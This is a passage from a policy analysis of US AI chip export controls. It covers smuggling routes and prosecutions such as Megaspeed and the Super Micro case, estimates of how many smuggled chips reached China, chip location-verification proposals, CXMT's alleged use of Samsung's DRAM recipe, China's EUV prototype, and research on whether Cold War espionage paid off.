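Some of this disagreement is about values, such as how much income or openness is worth giving up for security. Much of it, though, turns on matters of fact:

- How many restricted chips do Chinese users get anyway? Tens of thousands would leave the chokepoint view standing. Something near a million would be hard for it to survive.
- What is stolen manufacturing knowledge worth to a factory that can't buy the best machines? The more it can replace them, the stronger the case for guarding people and files as closely as equipment.
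- How much of an American model can a competitor obtain by hacking, through an insider or by collecting its answers, and how many chips does the competitor still need afterwards?
- How far have the controls slowed Chinese AI up to now, and how much of China's progress in chips would have happened without them?
- Do investment rules and cyber defence stop transfers that chip controls miss, or do they mostly add cost and work for the same officials?

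## How many restricted chips reach Chinese users anyway

By the end of 2025 smugglers had probably brought several hundred thousand restricted AI chips into China, and Chinese companies were lawfully renting many more in other countries. Nobody has an exact count, because smugglers hide their sales and most of the court cases that would reveal more are still open. But few people now deny that large-scale smuggling happens. Jensen Huang, who said in May 2025 that there was no evidence of it, told the Senate on 3 December 2026 that he believes it is happening.

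### How the chips get there

Most known schemes depend on resale. Until last month, exporters could send AI chips to Malaysia or Thailand without a licence. A buyer there orders servers (data-centre computers, which usually hold eight AI chips each) and ships them on to China or Hong Kong. C4ADS (2026), a Washington research group that works from public records, traced 50 such shipments, worth about $13.4 million, through Vietnam, India and Malaysia between 2023 and 2025. Under pressure from Washington, Malaysia began to require permits for American AI chips in 2025, and its customs officers have since caught some shipments. In June 2026 they seized 72 servers declared as "computer components" and worth 52.9 million ringgit, according to The Straits Times' *Malaysian Customs seizes AI chips worth $16.7m at Kuala Lumpur airport* (2026) (the headline is in Singapore dollars). Fortune's *Malaysia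 intercepted $12.2 million shipment of servers with AI chips* (2026) describes a similar seizure in October.

The buyer is often a front company set up to look harmless to the seller. In a Tampa case, prosecutors allege that a firm called Janford Realtor bought chips for China and had never completed a property deal. Smugglers also use false paperwork and labels to hide where the chips are going or who made them. EconoTimes' *Five U.S. Cases Trace Alleged Routes for Nvidia Equipment to China* (2026) describes a Los Angeles case in which the shipping labels gave Malaysia or Singapore as the destination, and a Houston case in which warehouse workers allegedly replaced Nvidia's markings with labels for "SANDKYAN", a brand that doesn't exist.

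Chinese-owned firms can also use the gap McGuire described to buy chips inside the United States without a licence. They would need a licence to send the chips to China, but by then the original seller is no longer involved.

Rented chips add to the computing power that Chinese developers can use, but they don't count as smuggled. In March 2025 Chinese engineers flew to Malaysia with hard drives full of data, planning to build AI models on Nvidia servers there and take the models home, according to a Wall Street Journal report that Fortune (2025) summarised. Before the rule of November 2026, a Chinese company could generally do this lawfully if the chips belonged to someone else.

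Chinese law doesn't forbid selling smuggled chips once they are inside China, so dealers can advertise them openly. Grunewald (2026), who has studied chip smuggling for several years, describes one case in *What’s going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?* Chinese financing documents indicate that an online liquor seller's subsidiary sold banned Nvidia servers to a drone distributor, and that Moonshot AI, the developer of the Kimi models, now rents them. Moonshot disputes the documents.

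### Megaspeed

Megaspeed rented chips to Chinese companies, and prosecutors allege that it also received chips as part of a smuggling scheme. It began in 2023 as an offshore unit of 7Road, a Chinese gaming company with state-backed investors, according to Tom's Hardware. 7Road sold the unit to a British Virgin Islands company owned by Alice Huang, who is not related to Jensen Huang.

Thairath Online reports that Alice Huang's company sold Megaspeed within about three weeks of the October 2023 rule on Chinese companies abroad, to a new Singapore company owned by Tan Yong Pong, a Singaporean who is now its chief executive. Four days after the sale, Nvidia made Megaspeed an official cloud partner. On paper Megaspeed was now purely Singaporean, so suppliers could ship to it without a licence.

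EconoTimes, summarising Chris McGuire's analysis, reports that Megaspeed had no customers at that point and no experience of running data centres. It ended 2023 with $33 million in assets and $5.7 million in cash. By November 2025 it had imported about 136,000 Nvidia chips, more than half of them Blackwell chips. The imports were worth at least $4.6 billion, roughly 140 times its assets at the end of 2023. Alibaba became a major customer and reportedly lent Megaspeed money, taking its Malaysian business as security. New York Times reporters who visited the Singapore office in 2025 found two employees.

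Nvidia put Megaspeed on an internal no-sale list in June 2025, but server makers and other companies that already had Nvidia chips could still sell them to it. Megaspeed imported another $787 million worth after the ban, according to *Megaspeed imported $787m of Nvidia chips after the 2025 ban* (Stanciuc, 2026). One possible supplier is Aivres, the American affiliate of the restricted Chinese server maker Inspur.

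The main factual dispute is whether Megaspeed's chips stayed in Southeast Asia. In late 2025, Nvidia searched for them at the US government's request and found about 86,000, which left 50,000 missing. Nvidia told American officials that it had visited eight data-centre operators, but two of them said they didn't have Megaspeed's servers. Nvidia later said that it had visited more warehouses and identified "substantially" all of the chips, but didn't say how many were there. It is unusual to keep chips worth perhaps $1.7 billion in warehouses, where they earn nothing and lose value as newer ones come out. Delays in building data centres could explain why they were stored, and an independent count would settle whether they are all still in the region.

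Jensen Huang's account has changed. In May 2025 he said there was no evidence of AI chips being diverted to China, and Nvidia cut off Megaspeed the following month. At the Senate hearing he said, "Regretfully, I do believe that computers are being smuggled with our chips in it" (Mollman and Feldman, 2026, *Jensen Huang hearing*). He also testified that he may have learned around 2025 that some chips could have gone to China. If he learned this before May, his public denial was wrong when he made it. Senator Elizabeth Warren accused him of lying to the public and to investors (Hendrix, 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*). Huang maintains that Nvidia followed the law and never sold restricted chips to a customer it believed was diverting them.

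He has also admitted to an affair with Alice Huang, whom some American officials suspect of ties to Chinese intelligence. In Huang's written statement, he denied giving her confidential information or believing that she was a spy.

The Justice Department was already leading a criminal investigation of Megaspeed when it brought the first related charges on 8 December. Prosecutors accuse Shuwei Shao, a Chinese electronics executive, of paying for Nvidia servers on behalf of Megaspeed and its customers and arranging their shipment to China. *DOJ links Megaspeed to multibillion-dollar Nvidia-chip smuggling scheme* (Farrell, 2026) reports that a co-founder of the American server maker Super Micro allegedly told a broker to buy more than 1,000 servers through a Japanese front company and send them to Megaspeed. Prosecutors also allege that a Megaspeed executive, whose career matches Alice Huang's,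 stepped down as managing director in November 2023 but kept "a leadership role". If so, the change of ownership that month may not have changed who ran the company.

These are allegations so far, and no court has found that Megaspeed sent a chip to China. Megaspeed has categorically denied smuggling, and prosecutors have not charged Alice Huang. They also haven't accused Nvidia or Jensen Huang of taking part (Oreskovic, 2026, *DOJ charges three tech executives in Nvidia chip smuggling scheme involving Megaspeed*). But nobody seriously disputes that Megaspeed, a company with almost no money or history, obtained billions of dollars' worth of chips and rented many of them to Chinese customers.

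### The other prosecutions

The new charges extend a case that prosecutors opened in March 2026, which the Department of Justice announced in *Three Charged With Conspiring To Unlawfully Divert U.S. Artificial Intelligence Technology*. It is the largest of five American prosecutions. EconoTimes counted 14 defendants across the five before Shao was charged. The prosecutions have led to guilty pleas and judgments, and a court excluded key evidence in one of them. Singapore and Taiwan have also brought cases.

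The table lists the main cases. Most of the chip counts come from *Diversion and resale* (2026) by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI computing power.

| Case | Alleged or admitted size | Where it stands |
|---|---|---|
| Super Micro, New York | $2.5 billion of servers | Broker Willy Sun pleaded guilty; co-founder Wally Liaw pleaded not guilty and is due in court in May 2027; Steven Chang is at large; prosecutors added Shao in December |
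| Hao Global | 1,776 H100s | Plea deal, under which the chips probably reached China |
| Janford Realtor, Tampa | About 400 A100s | Four people charged in November 2025 |
| Shipments through Thailand | Millions of dollars of chips | Three people charged |
| Aperia, Singapore | About 10,000 H100s, worth $250 million | Chief executive pleaded not guilty |
| Keelung, Taiwan | 130 B300 servers, 74 of which allegedly entered China | Nine people indicted in August 2026 |

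Gerut (2025) covered the arrests in the Tampa case in *Four accused in black-market scheme to smuggle hundreds of Nvidia GPUs*. The Thai route appears in the Department of Justice's *Chinese National and Two U.S. Citizens Charged with Conspiring to Smuggle*.

The Super Micro case also has the best evidence of how smugglers get past inspections. In August 2025 the company's compliance team recorded 2,107 servers at a buyer in Southeast Asia. Prosecutors allege the machines were dummies and the real ones had already gone to China. They also say one auditor was away, staying with a buyer in the region. In December 2025, the night before a Commerce Department inspection, a recording allegedly captured Sun and others using a hair dryer to move serial-number stickers from one machine to another. Sun then answered the inspectors' questions while posing as an assistant from the buyer's law firm.

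Prosecutors haven't named the buyer. Bloomberg's *US Said to Suspect Nvidia Chips Smuggled to Alibaba Via Thailand* (2026) identified it as OBON, a Bangkok company, and reported that Alibaba was one of the final customers. Quartz (2026) notes that American authorities haven't publicly accused either company. Alibaba denies any dealings with OBON or Super Micro and says it has never used banned Nvidia chips in its data centres. Still, the size of the orders should have raised concern. Grunewald calculates that $2.5 billion of servers would need more than 100 megawatts of data-centre capacity, and all of Thailand has only a few hundred.

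C4ADS found procurement records showing that Chinese universities and research institutes bought at least 56 restricted Nvidia chips, worth $1.7 million, between July 2025 and January 2026. The purchases were parts of much larger contracts with little-known suppliers. Most of the buyers have ties to the government and the defence industry, and Yang (2026) reported in *Blacklisted Chinese universities procured Nvidia chips, records show* that some are on American blacklists. Fifty-six chips are too few to train a leading model but plenty for a research group. C4ADS counted only chips named in the documents over six months, so the true number is almost certainly higher. The records also show the limits of the Entity List, which can stop an American company from selling to a military university but not a Chinese dealer who already has the chips.

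### Estimates of the total

Court records cover only the smugglers who got caught. Grunewald and Fist (2025), in *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority*, made an early estimate of the whole trade for the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank. They multiplied the number of dealers in China by the number of chips each one sold in a year. Their central estimate for 2024 was about 140,000 chips, but the range ran from 20,000 to 800,000 because both inputs are uncertain. As a rough check, CNAS (2025) found 132 listings for restricted chips on three Chinese online marketplaces. Sellers' claimed stock suggested a total of around 100,000 H100s.

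Epoch AI's April 2026 estimate is more recent and more elaborate. It converts different chips into "H100-equivalents" by comparing their speed on 8-bit numbers, so a B200 counts as a little over two H100s. It then calculates the total in two ways.

First, Epoch added up the chips that prosecutors and journalists said had been diverted by the end of 2025, which came to nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents. It reduced that figure because some allegations may be false and some chips may never have reached China, then increased it to allow for smuggling that nobody noticed. The second adjustment matters far more. Suppose that half of the alleged amount, 150,000, really arrived, and that investigators detect a quarter of all smuggling:

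150,000 ÷ 0.25 = 600,000

A detection rate of 80% would put the total smuggled under 190,000, and a rate of 10% would put it at 1.5 million. Epoch considered that whole range plausible. Its middle rate of about 25% drew on research into tax evasion and corporate fraud, which may or may not be a good guide to chip smuggling. This method gave a central estimate of 530,000.

Epoch also updated the CNAS method of counting dealers to 2025 and expanded it to include buyers who arrange their own smuggling, which gave about 700,000. Combining Epoch's two methods produced an estimate of 660,000, with a 90% range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. ChinaTalk's Aqib Zakaria had reached a lower figure by extending the CNAS estimate to 2025.

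| Estimate | Period | Number of chips | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grunewald and Fist | 2024 | about 140,000 | about 100,000 |
| Zakaria | 2024–2025 | 378,000 | 452,000 |
| Epoch AI | 2024–2025 | 466,000 | 663,000 |

The agreement is less reassuring than it looks because the three estimates aren't fully independent. Zakaria started from the CNAS figure, and Epoch's count of dealers borrowed CNAS's assumptions. Super Micro and Megaspeed also make up almost nine tenths of Epoch's list of allegations, and neither case has come to trial. If Nvidia did find all of Megaspeed's chips in warehouses, the list's total falls by about two fifths. Epoch allowed for this by letting the Megaspeed figure go as low as zero. For Super Micro, prosecutors had given a definite figure for only $510 million of servers that reached China.

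Other evidence suggests a higher number. According to The Information, two people who know Alice Huang said she helped arrange shipments of about 240,000 banned chips into China, roughly half of Epoch's total. Grunewald, who relays this, notes that nobody knows how many of these chips were also Megaspeed purchases.

Customs records give a way to estimate smuggling without relying on dealers or informants. Juniewicz's *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia* found that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. At the prices in the Super Micro case, the difference would pay for around 100,000 chips. Trade statistics often disagree for innocent reasons, such as one country recording where goods were made and the other recording their next stop. Still, a gap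 this large in this particular product is hard to dismiss, and it covers only one country on the smuggling route.

How much this matters depends on what China had without it. Epoch's figures imply that China had obtained about 1.2 million H100-equivalents by lawful import and its own production. The smuggled share is then

smuggled ÷ (smuggled + 1.2 million)

which comes to about 35% for the central estimate, 19% for the low one and 57% for the high one. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* has a larger total of 2.8 million, with a range from 1.8 to 4.8 million, because it includes chips that Chinese companies rent abroad. On that basis, smuggled chips are nearer a quarter. Grunewald thinks that smuggled and rented chips together are probably almost half of China's AI computing power.

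Smuggling makes less difference to America's lead in computing power. Epoch's total for smuggled chips is about 3% of the world's AI computing power, and 72% of the computing power added since 2022 has ended up in the United States, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*. Very roughly, then, smuggling has cut the American advantage over mainland China from about thirteen times to between eight and nine times.

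Smuggling has gone far beyond the tens of thousands of chips Dario Amodei expected to get through. At the prices in known cases, the 466,000 chips in Epoch's estimate would have cost roughly $12 billion to $16 billion, more than the $10 billion he thought would be hard to hide. He was right that smuggling on this scale leaves traces, but investigators mostly found them after the chips were gone. The total is still below the millions of chips he thought the most advanced AI would need.

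### Whether better enforcement could stop it

BIS has few resources for enforcing the controls. Its enforcement budget is $122 million a year, according to SoftwareSeni, a software company's website and not a strong source. That is about a twentieth of the value of the servers in the Super Micro case alone. As recently as 2025, BIS reportedly had a single export control officer for all of Southeast Asia and Australia. One person can't visit many data centres, and inspectors who do visit may be shown dummy servers.

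More staff would help most before a sale, while the seller still has the chips. The warning signs in these cases were clear. Megaspeed had $33 million in assets and went on to buy billions of dollars' worth of chips, and OBON's reported orders would have used a large part of Thailand's data-centre capacity. A bank that had to check where the money came from would probably have asked about both. C4ADS's *AI Chips Fact Sheet* (2026) recommends that middlemen face stricter checks and that chipmakers verify that only authorised buyers receive their products. But each company in the chain can claim to know only its own customer. Huang told senators that chips probably leaked through Nvidia's "customer's customer's customer". That may be true, and it is also a reason to make someone responsible for the whole chain. Nvidia has since created a board committee on export controls and the posts of chief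 compliance officer and head of global intelligence.

As introduced in 2025, the Chip Security Act would require makers of controlled chips to include a way to verify the chips' location. It would also require exporters to tell BIS if they learn that chips have been diverted.

The usual proposal relies on the speed of light. A trusted computer at a known place sends the chip a random number, and the chip signs it with a secret key and sends it back. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond, and this one has to go both ways, so

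maximum distance in km = 100 × reply time in milliseconds

A chip that replies to a computer in Kuala Lumpur within 5 milliseconds must be within 500 kilometres of it. Southern China is more than 1,500 kilometres away, so a reply from there would take at least 15 milliseconds. A smuggler can delay the reply, but that only makes the chip seem further away.

This would have made the alleged Super Micro scheme much harder, because dummy servers have no key and can't respond, and new stickers don't change what the chip inside reports. It could also have shown in an afternoon whether Megaspeed's 50,000 missing chips were in Malaysia, if they were plugged in and online. BIS could send an inspector to look for a chip that didn't respond, but the missing response wouldn't prove that the chip was in China, since it might be in a box or on an isolated network. The secret key would also need strong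 protection, because an attacker who extracted it could have another device respond in the chip's place.

In August 2025 Nvidia objected to building controls into its chips, arguing that hidden kill switches and back doors would give hackers a way in and destroy customers' trust in American technology. The worry about customers was real, since Chinese regulators had just summoned the company over suspected back doors in the H20. But the security argument is much weaker against a location check, which only has to report where the chip is, than against a kill switch, which lets an outsider turn the chip off. Nvidia has since developed Fleet Intelligence, software that Huang told the Senate helps to detect smuggling. The company originally offered it as an optional service for customers to install, which smugglers have good reason not to do.

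Even a compulsory and reliable location check would not have revealed Alibaba's use of Megaspeed's chips in Malaysia, because those chips were where they were supposed to be. Finding out who rents a chip means checking the data centre's customers, whose owners can be as hard to trace as Megaspeed's. Location checks would also do little about chips already in China. Nvidia might be able to add the feature to some of them through a software update, but their owners wouldn't install it, and the chips can keep working for years.

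## Whether stolen manufacturing knowledge can replace the machines

A country that makes its own AI chips doesn't need to smuggle them, but it does need machines and people who know how to run them. Export controls are much better at stopping machines than knowledge. An advanced lithography system weighs 180 tons and is hard to smuggle, while an engineer can carry useful knowledge home in a notebook or in memory.

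Former Samsung employees brought stolen manufacturing knowledge to the Chinese memory maker ChangXin Memory Technologies (CXMT), which could still buy its machines abroad. CXMT is now the world's fourth-largest producer of DRAM, a type of memory chip. In a Shenzhen laboratory, former ASML employees are trying to build an extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machine, which China has never been able to buy. Their machine has not yet made a working chip.

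### Samsung's recipe at CXMT

CXMT makes dynamic random-access memory (DRAM), the working memory of phones and computers. DRAM chips are also stacked to make the high-bandwidth memory used beside AI processors. CXMT was founded in June 2016, the same year Samsung became the first company to develop an 18-nanometre DRAM process.

A memory maker's process recipe lists, in order, the steps for making a chip and gives the machine, temperature, pressure and other settings for each. Samsung's had roughly 600 steps. South Korean prosecutors say the company spent five years and about 1.6 trillion won ($1.1 billion) on the process, according to 권 (2026), in *HBM 잘나가자 삼성·SK하이닉스에 특허공세…美 소송부터 中 기술유출까지*.

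Developing a recipe costs so much because a chip has to come through every step intact. CXMT's version had 615 steps. If a chip has a 99% chance of surviving each one, its chance of surviving them all is

0.99⁶¹⁵ ≈ 0.2%

At 99.9% per step it rises to about 54%, and at 99.99% to about 94%. Real DRAM can tolerate more faults than this calculation implies, since designers add spare memory cells to replace faulty ones, but engineers still have to get hundreds of settings almost exactly right. A competitor who copies the settings can skip much of that work. The copied settings help less when a machine starts to drift or an unfamiliar fault appears. Handling those problems takes tacit knowledge, the skill people acquire by practice and never fully write down, and factories usually get it by hiring people who have it.

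Several trials in Seoul concern how much CXMT took from Samsung. On 22 April 2026 the Seoul Central District Court sentenced Jeon, who had worked at Samsung for 28 years, to seven years in prison for leaking protected national technology. (South Korean reports give only surnames.) The judges found that he had conspired with others and used Samsung's technology knowing it had been leaked. They doubted that Samsung had paid its staff enough for keeping its secrets, and counted this in his favour. *100% 삼성 것"... 중국 유명 반도체회사, 이런 식으로 제품 만들고 있다* (채, 2026) is the fullest account and draws on the newspaper JoongAng Ilbo.

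Jeon denied the charges at his trial but has since become the main witness against CXMT, his former employer. In August 2026 he told a court that CXMT's chief executive and chief technology officer had intended from the start to steal Samsung's recipe. He said the company started with no laboratories and "no intention of developing technology through its own research" (Tom's Hardware's *CXMT planned to use stolen Samsung IP to develop its DRAM*). On 9 September he admitted his part at his own appeal and apologised to Samsung.

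In Jeon's account, CXMT's first attempt at a recipe was poor. Then Park, an engineer who had worked on Samsung's 18-nanometre process, joined the company. Investigators found that in September 2016, before he left Samsung, Park had copied process information by hand onto 12 pages of a notebook. JoongAng Ilbo reports that after Park joined, CXMT quickly completed its 615-step recipe and hardly changed the order of the steps again. If those 12 pages held the whole recipe, each covered about 50 steps.

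Jeon's own evidence that the recipe was Samsung's is indirect, because he inferred it from an equipment order. In 2018 CXMT ordered 1.5 trillion won of equipment at once, enough for its full target capacity. Jeon testified that nobody would do this without a recipe that was sure to work, and that he was therefore "100%" certain where it came from. He is well placed to judge, since his job at Samsung was to estimate the cost of factory equipment. But he was also appealing against a seven-year sentence, which gave him a reason to be helpful.

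Prosecutors go further than the court has. They allege that CXMT had a written plan, "Project Hefei", named after its home city. Leaked court documents, which Tom's Hardware's *Chinese chipmaker CXMT allegedly used a written roadmap to steal Samsung DRAM* describes, give this timetable:

| Alleged step | Date |
|---|---|
| Obtain Samsung's recipe | September 2016 |
| Hire key Samsung engineers | October 2016 |
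| Finish research and development | July 2017 |
| Produce 10,000 wafers a month | August 2018 |

The first date matches Park's notebook, which makes the plan more believable. CXMT badly missed the last date, and JoongAng Ilbo dates its mass production of 18-nanometre DRAM to 2023. The planned date and the 2023 date may not mark quite the same milestone, but if the plan is genuine, it allowed two years for copying that took about seven.

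Most of the other defendants say they did not know that anyone had brought in a stolen recipe. They say former Samsung engineers pooled their experience and worked out the process from memory. A court may have to decide which account is true. The answer matters for guilt, but less for whether controls can stop such transfers, because in both accounts people hired by CXMT brought the technology with them. CXMT offered them at least twice their old pay after tax. Prosecutors say that members of its second development team received 1.5 to 3 billion won each ($1.1 to 2.1 million) over four to six years. Some of the Koreans officially joined a fertiliser company, and CXMT's executives reportedly code-named Samsung "Yellow Mountain".

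South Korean investigators found all this by chance. In 2022 they were investigating the theft of another company's equipment designs, a case that involved Kim, CXMT's first head of development. They searched a server and found a presentation with photographs of Samsung's recipe. An appeal court sentenced Kim to six years, but in February 2026 the Supreme Court sent the case back because the lower court hadn't ruled separately on acquiring, using and passing on the secrets. Park is in China and wanted by Interpol. No court ruled on Jeon until nearly ten years after the notebook, and by then CXMT's factories were running.

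CXMT now has about 10% of the world DRAM market. Its wafer output has grown eighteenfold in a few years, according to TechSpot's *Chinese memory firm CXMT relied on leaked Samsung technology to skip years* (2026). The article adds that Samsung might use the sworn testimony to ask a US trade commission to block CXMT's products. Prosecutors estimate that the leak cost Samsung 5 trillion won ($3.6 billion) in sales in 2024 alone. That is probably the weakest figure in the case, because CXMT also had state money and a large home market, and nobody can say how much it would have sold using a process it had developed itself.

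This began six years before the October 2022 chip controls. In 2016 and 2018, CXMT could order equipment from American, Dutch and Japanese suppliers like any other customer. A recipe is written for particular machines, so a factory with different ones has to work out many of the settings again. CXMT's case therefore shows that stolen knowledge is valuable to a factory that has the right machines.

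Fujian Jinhua, another Chinese DRAM company of the same period, lost its suppliers. American prosecutors accused it of obtaining designs stolen from Micron, and in October 2018 the Commerce Department put it on the Entity List. American equipment makers withdrew their engineers, and Jinhua's plans for mass production stalled. A judge later acquitted Jinhua, so it may not have had stolen secrets, but whatever knowledge it had was of little use once the suppliers had left.

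### The prototype in Shenzhen

*Inside China's 'Manhattan Project' to rival Western chip power* (Reuters, December 2025) reported that a secret government project in Shenzhen had built a prototype EUV lithography machine. The machine had been running since early 2025 and filled nearly a whole factory floor. It produced EUV light but had not made a working chip.

The first difficulty is producing the light. ASML's machines fire lasers at droplets of molten tin 50,000 times a second, which turns the tin into plasma at about 200,000 degrees Celsius. The plasma gives off EUV light. Glass lenses would absorb this light, so the machine focuses it with mirrors, which must be extremely smooth. According to heise online's *China is said to have a functioning EUV lithography system*, if such a mirror were as big as the Earth, its largest bump would be the size of a toy car. ASML itself has only one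 supplier for some of these mirrors, the German company Zeiss.

The Shenzhen team includes recently retired, Chinese-born engineers from ASML, who worked in the laboratory under false names. China began a drive to recruit chip experts abroad in 2019, offering signing bonuses of 3 to 5 million yuan ($420,000 to $700,000). One recruit was Lin Nan, formerly ASML's head of light source technology, whose team in Shanghai filed eight patents on EUV light sources in 18 months. People close to the project told Reuters that copying the machine would have been nearly impossible without the ASML veterans.

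The team had more trouble getting parts than recruiting people. It took components from older ASML machines and bought others second-hand, sometimes through chains of companies that hid the final buyer. It also used export-restricted parts from Nikon and Canon in Japan. About 100 recent graduates take apart and reassemble lithography parts while a camera films each desk, and those who succeed get a bonus. None of this has produced mirrors as good as Zeiss's. A Chinese optics institute in Changchun got the prototype working with its own optical system, but Reuters' sources said the optics still needed much refinement and were a major reason the machine lagged behind ASML's.

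China's government wants working chips from the prototype by 2028, while people close to the project think 2030 is more realistic. Working chips by either date would still be a long way from mass production. ASML had its first working prototype in 2001 and sent machines to research partners from 2006, but Samsung and TSMC only began commercial production with ASML's machines in 2018 and 2019. If the Shenzhen project took as long as ASML, its machines would reach commercial production in about 2043.

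China will probably develop EUV machines faster than ASML did, because ASML had to find out whether EUV lithography could work at all, and Chinese engineers know that it does and roughly how. Jeff Koch, a former ASML engineer who is now an analyst, told Reuters that a Chinese machine was "just a question of timeline". *A forecast of Chinese DUV and EUV photolithography progress* (Low, Turner and Dean, 2026) starts from ASML's history and forecasts large-scale commercial use of Chinese EUV machines in the late 2030s. It notes that an EUV machine has more than 100,000 components and that ASML relies on 5,100 suppliers. It also quotes a more optimistic analyst, Dylan Patel, who expects "pre-commercial" Chinese EUV machines by 2030. The two forecasts don't necessarily conflict, because ASML's own machines were pre-commercial for 13 years.

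News since then has mostly fitted the slower forecasts. The prototype had still not produced any chips by August 2026, according to *Chinese chipmaking tool roadmaps examined* (James, 2026). In October, Richard Yu, a senior Huawei executive, confirmed that China was developing EUV lithography, as WinFuture reported in *Huawei bestätigt die Entwicklung chinesischer EUV-Lithografie* (2026). Reuters had relied on anonymous sources, so Yu's confirmation supports its general account, but not the details.

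A week later a Shanghai start-up, Langdao Silex, showed an EUV light source that it said was 90% Chinese-made. Its power was 15 watts, and Li (2026), in *China's 90%-localized EUV light source debuts at 15W*, put it three to five years from mass production. ASML's first production machines used about 250 watts and exposed about 125 wafers an hour. If speed rises in proportion to power, a 15-watt source gives

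125 × 15 ÷ 250 = 7.5 wafers an hour

and a factory can't pay for such expensive machines at that rate. Ahn Jin-ho, who works on EUV at Hanyang University in Seoul, suspects that such announcements are partly meant to persuade Washington that its restrictions are pointless. He told Jo (2026), in *China talks up EUV progress, but gap with ASML remains wide*, that China had also caused a stir some years ago with a DUV machine, and that he had yet to hear of anyone using it in mass production.

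That older technology has the same bottleneck. The Financial Times reported in September that China's flagship DUV machine uses Zeiss lenses, although Zeiss says it sells lithography optics only to ASML (Stanciuc (2026), in *China's answer to ASML runs on German lenses*).

CXMT and the Shenzhen laboratory both hired experienced people from the leading company in their field. CXMT's recruits knew how to use machines that suppliers would deliver and maintain. The laboratory's ASML veterans know how an EUV machine works, but ASML buys its mirrors from Zeiss, whose staff know how to polish them. Knowing how smooth a mirror has to be isn't enough to make one. Other suppliers have their own specialized skills. A process recipe can be stolen from a single company, but a country that wants to copy the machine has to learn from many companies or repeat their work. China may manage this in time.

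The stolen recipes that matter most in the near future are therefore probably those for machines China already has. It imported about 180 DUV machines between 2021 and 2024, according to Low and colleagues. If a Chinese factory learned how a better factory gets more good chips out of the same equipment, it could use that knowledge at once, without a shipment that customs could inspect.

### What spying did for East Germany

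The best measurement of what stolen technology is worth comes from the Cold War. East Germany's Ministry for State Security, the Stasi, kept a database of the scientific and technical information sent by its informants in the West. In *Industrial Espionage and Productivity* (2020), the economists Albrecht Glitz and Erik Meyersson matched the database's entries to the performance of East German industry between 1970 and 1989. They concluded that without the spying, East German productivity relative to West German would have been 13.3% lower at the end of the Cold War.

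The database holds 189,725 items from 2,968 informants. Stasi staff gave each item keywords such as "microelectronics" or "metallurgy", and the economists used these to assign items to 16 industries. Computers and electronics received by far the most. For each industry they then calculated total factor productivity, which is the output that a given amount of labour and equipment produces, in both countries. In simplified form, they estimated

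change in the West–East gap over three years = effect × (items received in the previous three years ÷ East German output) + other influences

The other influences included patent applications in both countries, the initial size of the gap, and anything that affected an entire industry or period. In an industry that received one standard deviation more information (a measure of how much a quantity varies), the gap shrank by about 7 percentage points over three years, according to the working paper by Glitz and Meyersson (2017).

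This result could be misleading if the Stasi sent its spies to industries that it already expected to catch up. The economists therefore looked at what happened when informants stopped reporting, perhaps because they had retired or lost their jobs, since these losses of information probably had little to do with an industry's prospects. The estimated effect became larger, though not by a statistically significant amount. They also tested whether the spying appeared to help 18 other developed countries that had never seen the information. It didn't, so the pattern in East Germany is unlikely to be a coincidence.

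Most of East Germany's benefit from spying came from very few stolen items. The Stasi rated only 2.8% of those it assessed as "very valuable", and these had a far larger effect than the rest. Spying helped most in industries where East Germany was already close to the West. The estimated effect was about twelve times larger in the quarter of cases with the smallest gap than in the quarter with the largest. In the latter, it was too small to distinguish from zero. Engineers can use a stolen document only if they understand it and have most of what it requires. If China is similar, theft will help it most in fields where it is already strong, and less in lithography.

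In electronics, stolen technology slowed East Germany's decline but did not reverse it. West German productivity in the sector was 4.8 times the East German level in 1972 and 5.2 times in 1989. The working paper estimates that it would have been 6.6 times without spying. Meyersson, quoted by OODA Loop, has called espionage "a way to keep up", not a way to become a world leader.

One reason may be that spying displaced research at home. East German industries that received more stolen information later applied for fewer patents. The loss of research may be smaller than the loss of patents, since a company that has copied a foreign design has good reason not to describe it in a patent application. Still, historians who studied individual firms came to a similar conclusion. Spying was cheap for the state in any case. The foreign intelligence service had an operating budget of roughly 31 million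 marks a year, counting East and West German marks together, while the economists put the benefit in 1988 at roughly 7.3 billion West German marks.

East Germany also tried to copy a memory chip. In November 1986 the head of the optics company Carl Zeiss Jena asked the Stasi for documents and samples of the one-megabit DRAM, then the most advanced kind. In 1988 informants delivered a sample and information on how to make it. The company showed its own first samples that year but never reached mass production. Like CXMT thirty years later, it had a rival's secrets, but a Western embargo had cut it off from the best equipment. The comparison is imperfect because East Germany was also a small planned economy running out of money.

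The Soviet Union had similar trouble on a larger scale. In the late 1960s, its planners decided to base their mainframe computers on IBM's System/360. The first copies came out in 1972, two years after IBM had announced the next generation. Soviet factories also copied Intel's 8080 processor, but again could start only once the original was on sale. Soviet institutions used the copies for years, but each one committed the industry to a design that its inventor was about to replace. Stolen technology often led the Soviet Union to technical dead ends, according to The Diplomat's *How Does Industrial Espionage Affect Economic Growth* (2017).

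### Why complex technology is hard to copy

*Why China Has Not Caught Up Yet* (Gilli and Gilli, 2019) argues that countries that are behind no longer have an advantage in developing the most advanced weapons. Political scientists used to assume that such countries did, because they could copy what others had paid to invent. According to the paper, weapons became harder to copy as they became more complex, and this outweighed the help that imitators get from global trade and the internet.

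Andrea and Mauro Gilli compare two cases about a century apart. In 1906 Britain launched HMS Dreadnought, a battleship so powerful that it made earlier ones obsolete. Germany built comparable ships within a few years, because its shipyards, steelworks and gun makers already had most of the skills required. The other case is China's attempt to match American stealth fighters. China's fighters lagged, and its industry had particular trouble with jet engines. In *Andrea and Mauro Gilli on Why China Can't Steal Its Way* (Gady, 2019), the two explained that China should have been an easy case for copying. It was rich, it traded with the whole world, and its hackers had reportedly stolen files on American aircraft.

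They give two reasons. A country needs a very advanced industrial base before it can copy an advanced weapon, and building that base uses up most of what copying would save. The necessary knowledge has also become more tacit and is spread across large organisations, so no single person has all of it. They wrote in War on the Rocks that modern aircraft suffer from countless small, subtle problems, and that even minor imperfections can make them fail. A hacker who steals the final drawings gets the solutions to these problems without the experience gained in finding them.

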